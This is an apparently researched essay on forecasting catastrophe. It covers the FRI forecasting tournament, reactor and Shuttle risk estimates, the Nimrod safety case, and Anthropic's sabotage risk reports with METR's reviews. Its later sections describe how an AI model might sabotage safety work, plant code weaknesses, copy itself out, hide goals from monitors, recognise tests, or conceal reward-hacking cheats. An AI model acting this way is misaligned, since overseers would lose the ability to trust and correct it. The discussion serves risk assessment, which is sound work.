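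Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when being wrong is unlikely to embarrass them. In their study, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern is consistent with the explanation, but people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive late would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

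The comment-thread format may have made persuasion harder. In the online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details. Another wanted live calls instead. According to one commenter, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters also dropped out before the end.

The participating experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Their 3% median may therefore reflect the views of AI experts willing to spend months debating human extinction better than those of AI experts in general.

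### The questions that resolved

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
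| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad was the biggest surprise. The two groups' Brier scores for that question are

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for domain experts.

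Both scores are far worse than 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%. They are close because both groups thought gold very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times as much probability. That ratio better measures how far the result favours the experts.

A single surprise would mean little. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in every 43 tries, and a good forecaster who answers enough questions will sometimes look foolish. Four surprises in the same direction are more telling, but how much more depends on whether they had separate causes. If the four results were independent, their joint probabilities would be

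0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003 for superforecasters, or about 1 in 32,000, and

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002 for experts, or about 1 in 500.

Together, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have done badly on every question. In the extreme case, any future that included olympiad gold would also have included the other three results. The joint probabilities would then be 2.3% and 8.6%, and the evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The right ratio is between 3.7 and 65, probably closer to the lower end.

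Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on four AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. FRI's tournament opened in June 2022, and some of its teams argued that recent progress had been faster than predicted, but the participants still expected too little progress.

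Superforecasters and domain experts both overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

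In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. AI experts may know their field better than climate experts know theirs. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the speed of their own field, and in AI that optimism happened to be justified. Two fields are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

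Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule therefore did well overall, even though it was useless for AI benchmarks. Good average accuracy on a mixed set of questions can hide a serious weakness in one subject.

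The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median can't remove an error that most participants share, and most seem to have underestimated AI progress.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

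FRI found no consistent relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about AI. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared each group's median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlations between accuracy and estimates of several long-run risks. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A consistent relationship would have given readers some reason to move towards the more accurate forecasters' view.

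This result weakens a common argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, that people with better forecasting records are less worried about AI. Within the tournament, people with better records were not consistently less worried. For the same reason, the experts cannot claim that their higher estimates come from better overall judgment.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. Luck decides much of each score, and luck in the measurements pulls a correlation towards zero:

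observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores)

Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. The formula also assumes that risk beliefs are measured without error. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.15 to reach statistical significance, so at that reliability FRI would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. The missed correlation could have been positive or negative.

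Overall accuracy is also too broad a measure for deciding whom to trust about AI, because each participant's score combined AI with nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. On the AI questions, the more worried group did better. The domain experts gave the four results two and a half times as much probability on average as the other group did, and the AI experts' extinction estimate was eight times higher. But this compares only two groups, which also differ in occupation, social circle and willingness to stay in the tournament. It is too little evidence to outweigh the lack of correlation among individuals, though it is a reason to repeat the analysis using only AI questions.

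Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned and the sceptical participants made similar short-run forecasts. Two people who both gave an event a 10% chance get the same score whatever happens. Scoring most of the 38 questions could therefore show how good the participants were at forecasting, but not whose view of AI risk was right.

The tournament's low risk estimates came from one group of superforecasters at one time, and other forecasters with strong records are more worried. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the Metaculus community both did very well in a 2023 contest and both gave higher estimates of AI risk. Hadshar lists Metaculus at 1.9% for extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. The commenter admits that these are only a handful of cases and that he may have noticed them because he is worried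 himself.

### From faster progress to greater danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress have also underestimated the chance of catastrophe. The superforecasters' own answers support this up to a point. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or change the economy just as much, would arrive by 2070. The median answers were:

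| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because it includes only people who answered the later survey. By these medians, a superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than fourfold. Anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress should therefore raise it after the surprises of 2025, but by less than fourfold, because olympiad gold doesn't guarantee AGI.

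Most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction risk would remain even if both were certain that AGI would arrive. The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it, so most of the gap must come from beliefs about what happens after AGI arrives. For extinction by 2200, the experts' estimate is only a little more than twice the superforecasters'. Much of the disagreement was apparently about how quickly extinction would follow AGI, which no benchmark measures.

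In the teams' written arguments, some sceptics said that progress would need new breakthroughs, and the 2025 results count against that claim. Others argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. AI solving olympiad problems earlier than expected doesn't refute these three arguments. More capable AI could make an attack easier, but it could also help with defence and safety research, as some participants expected.

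A reader could instead use the AI questions to decide how much weight to give each group. Equal weights on the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% give a combined estimate of 1.7%. If the four results favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, the experts' weight rises to 79% and the combined estimate to 2.4%. If they favour the experts by 65 to 1, the estimate rises to 3.0%. The change is modest because the combined estimate cannot exceed the experts' figure. The calculation also assumes that the group that is better at forecasting benchmarks is better at forecasting extinction to the same degree, and the tournament provides very little evidence for that.

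Benchmark scores can also rise faster than useful ability. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. This could partly explain the surprise on MATH or MMLU, but it is a weak explanation for the olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

The forecasters' record on unlikely events supports their low estimates of catastrophic risk a little. Many resolved questions were about events that participants thought improbable, and those events mostly didn't happen. A catastrophe is more like those events than like a benchmark score. But a few years without a catastrophe is too little evidence to tell whether the risk is small or tiny.

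The tournament's participants expected AI software to improve more slowly than it did, and climate technology, which companies have to build and pay for, to advance faster than it did. If they had underestimated every kind of change, their estimates of catastrophe would probably be too low as well. But some routes to catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, depend mostly on software, while others depend on laboratories or factories. The tournament's errors might therefore bias estimates of different AI dangers in opposite directions.

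### Forecasts that state the link in advance

FRI's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, avoids some of this guesswork because FRI asked experts how a capability would change the risk before they knew whether the capability existed. FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

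Participants expected models to need years to match the virologists, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast would therefore have to raise their current risk estimate towards it immediately. This inference is stronger than the one from olympiad gold to extinction, because the experts themselves had estimated how much the capability would raise the risk.

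Nobody has tested whether they were right about that. A written test covers only part of what an attacker would need to do, and experts who misjudged when a capability would arrive may also have misjudged its effect. The record of epidemics won't soon show whether they were right. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1, using the method applied earlier to yearly risks of AI catastrophe.

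Laboratory trials can provide evidence much sooner. In 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, was running a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Active Site wanted forecasters to predict the results and to record beforehand how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Recording this beforehand makes it harder for people to dismiss a result later. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

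The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find similar questions for AI risk as a whole. In one project, it brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. In a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 such questions.

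Stating these links in advance also shows whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and says that a certain event, which has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, would raise the risk to 30%. The risk if the event doesn't happen, *x*, must then satisfy

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × *x* = 10%, so *x* = 5%.

If 2030 passes without the event, this person should halve the estimate. Someone who lists many events that would increase their concern, but none whose absence would reduce it, has made a mistake in probability. A sceptic who can name only reassuring evidence has made the same mistake.

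The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one if he does and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he doesn't. Other questions cover spending on computer research in the United States, the share of people in rich countries who are in work or looking for it, and the share of the American economy that comes from software. These outcomes measure AI's effects on the world more directly than test scores do, so they should be more useful for judging how well forecasters predict the consequences of AI capabilities.

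FRI's LEAP panel questions experts about AI repeatedly, so it can test whether they learn from their mistakes, which a single tournament can't. If its members underestimate progress, raise their forecasts and then underestimate progress again, they aren't learning enough. If they start to err in both directions, the surprises of 2025 may have been a temporary problem.

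## Safety cases and risk numbers in other industries

Forecasts about AI have had only a few years to prove right or wrong. Engineers began publishing probabilities of catastrophic failure for nuclear reactors and spacecraft decades ago, and some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened.

### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

The best-documented example is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost the US government about $4 million. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its charts gave accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

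At the time, commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only melt rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The published figure was 300 times lower, so nearly all the support for it came from calculation.

The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows the ways the plant's safety systems could then work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analysts had data on how often pumps and valves fail, and they used the trees to work out how to combine the numbers.

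The danger lies in combining them as if the failures were independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 0.00000000001,

or about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

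The NRC commissioned a review of the study in 1977, after a congressman expressed misgivings about its summary. The panel included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people with no previous involvement. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". Weaknesses such as poor treatment of failures with a common cause and a possibly incomplete list of accidents had probably lowered the estimate. The analysts had also raised it by often choosing cautious values for uncertain quantities and by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

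Reviewers more sympathetic to the industry disagreed with the other critics about the direction of the study's error, but agreed that it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the panel's findings with two earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute. It concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

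In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. In the statement, which Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress as NRC's chairman, the commission still supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing designs and ranking possible accidents. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The 1975 study's ranking of dangers was good enough to act on, even though its overall risk estimate was not. It had named small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

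### Which reactors and which accidents

Checking 1 in 20,000 against experience means dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation, and the result varies by a factor of six depending on what one counts. The table combines Raju's figures with several that NRC staff collected in a later set of answers to common questions about risk assessment.

| Reactors and accidents counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
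|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors worldwide with the same kinds of containment as Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| All reactors that ever supplied a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors worldwide, counting three accidents at Fukushima | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Reactors worldwide, counting only accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
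| American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

Every observed rate is at least five times the 1975 estimate. The last row is the fairest test because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 3,840 reactor-years is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is 17%, so Three Mile Island doesn't refute the estimate. It is stronger evidence against the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high, because at 1 in 240,000 the chance of an accident by then would have been only 1.6%.

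The worldwide record is much less compatible with 1 in 20,000. That rate implies 0.76 expected accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, but eight happened. If accidents were independent, eight or more would occur in about one in 700,000 histories of that length. Counting Fukushima as one accident leaves six, and six or more would occur in about one in 7,000. However, three of the eight accidents involved designs that the American study did not cover: two gas-cooled reactors in France and the graphite-moderated reactor at Chernobyl.

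Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contributed to the total years of operation. That is right for calculating a rate per reactor, but a significance test needs a different count, because one tsunami caused all three accidents and they are not independent evidence. Rose and Sweeting discuss this problem of accidents at the same site in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, and also find that severe accidents seem more frequent than people had anticipated. The first row of the table is also weak because someone chose that group of reactors after seeing the accident, and a group chosen that way will nearly always have a high rate.

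NRC staff object to all such pooling because it treats reactors with different designs, sites and regulators as interchangeable and ignores improvements made after each accident. They prefer assessments of individual plants, which in the United States range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. The average is about 1 in 20,000, the same as in 1975. The total for the whole fleet is also similar, but the staff call that largely coincidental because the earlier study did not include numbers for earthquakes, fires and floods.

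The objection is reasonable, but any plant owner could make it before an accident. According to the National Academies, the risk assessments that supported the licensing of Japanese reactors covered only events inside the plant, and nearly always one reactor at a time. Such assessments could not have captured the risk of a tsunami striking several reactors at once, however closely they described the plant.

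Predictions for newer designs are far lower still. Areva, a French manufacturer, put the core-damage frequency of its EPR reactor at 7.08 in 10 million per year, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju calculates that, given the accidents so far, the probability that the true frequency is as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. He stresses that the exact value depends on a simple model in which every reactor has the same constant risk, but he reaches the same conclusion when he allows for steady improvements in safety. The calculation is strong evidence against the industry's general practice of producing such numbers, but weaker evidence about any one new design, because the accidents happened in older reactors. The chance that those accidents are a poor guide to newer reactors is certainly greater than 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so Raju's figure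 is open to the same criticism of overconfidence as the manufacturers'.

The numbers for individual parts have proved much more accurate. NRC found the component failure rates in its risk models broadly consistent with operating experience. Four of the five types of safety system it examined also performed roughly as the models predicted, and the fifth had too little data. Most of the difficulty comes from combining the parts and from accidents that nobody put in the model. Yet the published ranges usually cover only uncertainty in the inputs, not in the model itself, and NRC staff warn readers to remember this when they see results with several significant digits.

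### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

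The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of exactly two losses is about 24%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1 in 1.1 million. The outcome therefore favours the engineers' figure by about 260,000 to 1. Few disputes about rare catastrophes are settled this clearly, and this one was because the managers' figure was so extreme and the true risk was high.

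A better estimate was available before the accident. Feynman described a safety official's study of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in about 1 of every 25 flights. Allowing for early mistakes and for the extra care taken over crewed flights, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but not 1 in 1,000. Managers instead argued from the shuttle's own successes. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed on *Challenger*. Because the seals had held on those earlier flights, managers took the damage as a sign of a safety margin. Feynman replied that the seals were not expected to erode at all, so the damage showed that the designers did not understand them.

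Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the first flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of losing a shuttle, and put it at about 1 in 10 on the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 on the last ones. Engineers could not have learned this from the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*, since a risk of 1 in 10 still leaves an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. The analysts had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew what had destroyed both shuttles. Anyone assessing the first flight would have had to allow for such faults without knowing what they were.

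### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked with a Ministry of Defence team to write a safety case for the Nimrod, which was meant to find this kind of danger.

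*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left open more than 40% of the hazards it identified and left more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

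The long record was good evidence against any danger that would have destroyed many Nimrods in 30 years. It was weaker evidence about rare failures in equipment added during that time, such as the air-to-air refuelling equipment fitted in the 1980s. The safety case should have examined those failures, but the people who prepared it used the record as a reason not to look hard.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. She recommended looking instead for ways the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave similarly suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" and making them shorter. Feakins and colleagues note that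 the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them.

Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias is real but deny that it is peculiar to them. An engineer who checks a system against a fixed standard can also see what she expects to see, and she may leave no argument for others to challenge. A written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. Good practice also requires writers to look for evidence against their own claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters makes this a formal step. On this view, the Nimrod safety case failed because the people who wrote it ignored the rules of a sound method. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to rely on safety cases, because a method that works only for people who already doubt their own system will fail the overconfident people who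 most need it.

Accident records could show whether safety cases work, but there is little data. Leveson found that most papers about safety cases explained how to write one or gave opinions, and did not test whether they worked. Offshore oil is the usual example in their favour. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. But only one had occurred in the industry's first 25 years or so, and at that rate the chance of going the next 34 years without another would be about one in four. A new regulator and better equipment were also introduced at about the same time, so any improvement would be hard to attribute to safety cases.

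### What AI safety cases leave out

AI researchers often justify using safety cases by pointing to their long use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues find that the AI versions lack several of the practices those industries follow.

Other industries start by listing every hazard, meaning anything that could cause harm, before deciding which ones matter. AI safety cases tend to start from a short list of catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that sometimes pursues a goal its developers did not intend is a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. An engineer in another industry would enter it in a *hazard log*, a running list of each danger, who is dealing with it and whether they have finished.

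Evidence should also come from the system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design. Firing birds into an engine is one test among many, and no regulator would approve an engine only because testing caused no crashes. For an AI model, evidence from earlier stages would include what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

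Someone must then decide whether the *residual risk*, what remains after every precaution, is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model learns dangerous facts from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. Training it on human feedback makes it refuse many harmful requests, but not all. The developer could then train it to reason about its safety rules before answering, which should reduce the risk further. A named *risk owner* has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. The risk owner also has to accept side effects, such as feedback training making the model more likely to flatter its users.

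They build these steps into a sample safety case with two branches, one for weapons and one for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each branch has separate arguments for development, release and the period after release. The example shows where evidence would go, not whether it is strong enough. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries will work for AI.

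One idea they borrow from British safety law fits existential catastrophe badly. The law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they can stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this helps when the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability looks intolerable. But if the harm were infinite, no precaution that reduced the risk could cost too much. The rule can be applied only after someone has put a finite value on the harm and a probability on the event, and that probability is disputed.

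The Nimrod also shows the limits of these practices. The people involved had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a duty to maintain safety throughout the aircraft's life, but they still missed the danger. The log did make their failure visible, because Haddon-Cave could count the hazards that nobody had closed. A similar log for an AI model would let an outsider compare a rating of "very low" with the number of dangers still under investigation. Whether the developer takes those dangers seriously depends more on its culture than on the log. An earlier paper from the UK's AI Security Institute implied that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, and the Nimrod and *Challenger* inquiries both support their view.

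### How far the comparison carries

These cases are famous because they ended badly. Thousands of other safety cases have covered chemical plants, railways and aircraft that never had a serious accident, so no inquiry reports were written about them. The Nimrod's safety case failed completely, but we can't infer from it how often that happens. A fair estimate would require following every safety case from some past year, whether or not the system later had an accident.

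This problem affects the reactor figures less, because they include all the years in which nothing went wrong. They also contain errors in the other direction, as NRC staff report that early experts overestimated how often accident-starting events would occur. The consistent fault in the reactor studies was that their ranges were too narrow, in the view of reviewers on both sides, rather than a bias towards optimism.

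AI developers can't use the size of that error to set their own error bars. The 1975 analysts had failure records for pumps, valves and pipes, and they could list a reactor's parts. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, and no one has a failure rate for models with hidden goals. Still, if error bars were too small by a factor of about 13 in a field with good data on components, AI developers have reason to publish wider ranges.

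AI developers can collect evidence about ordinary failures much faster than NASA could, because NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in 30 years, while a popular AI model completes far more tasks than that every minute. Evidence about failures that many copies share accumulates more slowly. Developers also often use one AI model to watch another, and if both have the same weakness, they can fail together, as Fukushima's generators did. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which engineers measuring the reliability of valves never had to consider.

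## Developers' risk reports and the outside reviews of them

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first complete argument that one of its models was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to practise for a time when company policy would require such documents, and that they knew of no complete example from another developer. They called it a risk report because it described the risk as they saw it, and because they thought "safety case" might imply that they had reduced the risk to a level the company had set beforehand.

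Without a fixed level, nobody can say whether the report passed or failed. Readers can still ask whether the evidence supports the rating, and Anthropic gave METR unpublished material so that METR could check this.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. This leaves out people who deliberately use a model to do harm. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low but not negligible" and made three general claims about the model:

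- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then considered nine ways the model could commit sabotage, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code or copying itself to an outside server. For each, it listed reasons to think the model would not try or would not succeed. The three claims also depend on one another. Anthropic trusted its tests of the model's goals partly because it thought the model was bad at hiding things, so if it was wrong about that, the claim about goals would also be weaker.

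Anthropic gave no probability because its authors did not think they understood the routes well enough to agree on a precise one. They could still have published their separate estimates. If those had ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, readers would have learned that "very low" covered a thousandfold range.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim in three ways. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the report states the right amount of certainty. *Adequacy of information* is whether the report explains its evidence clearly and completely. The reviewers also say whether they agree with the claim, since a badly argued claim can be true. They call an objection minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it casts real doubt on a claim without changing the conclusion, and critical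 if it would probably change the conclusion.

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
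| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

The main disagreement was about simple deception. Opus 4 works through hard problems in writing before it answers, and Anthropic argued that it could not plan anything complicated without leaving traces in that text. METR replied that behaving well during a test may not be complicated, since a model could learn in training to recognise tests and hide its intentions without writing down a plan. METR therefore thought that some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's goals and the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident". It still considered such hidden misbehaviour unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

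Another objection concerned whether Opus 4 had learned to conceal cheating. Models in training sometimes cheat by earning a reward without doing the task, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cases it caught. Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning then fell at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating, but METR saw no clear reason to expect that. If learning honesty and learning concealment could both produce this pattern, it doesn't help distinguish them.

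The review also uncovered a factual problem. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to leave them out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

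An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 had gone. The developer's report had improved, but readers can infer less about the risk from the lower count. Authors can remove an objection by finding better evidence, correcting a mistake or making a weaker claim, and the count doesn't distinguish between these. Readers also can't tell from a polished final version how well the developer reasoned before anyone corrected it. For its next review, METR (2026) published its assessments of both the first and the revised versions and recommended reading the assessment of the first.

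### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The company had promised such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed a threshold in the company's policy. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic could therefore no longer rely as heavily on the model's lack of ability, and three of the report's four claims were now about the model's goals.

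METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the version of 11 February, and METR graded a revised version from 3 March separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its tests, monitoring and outside checks found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
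| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those checks | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

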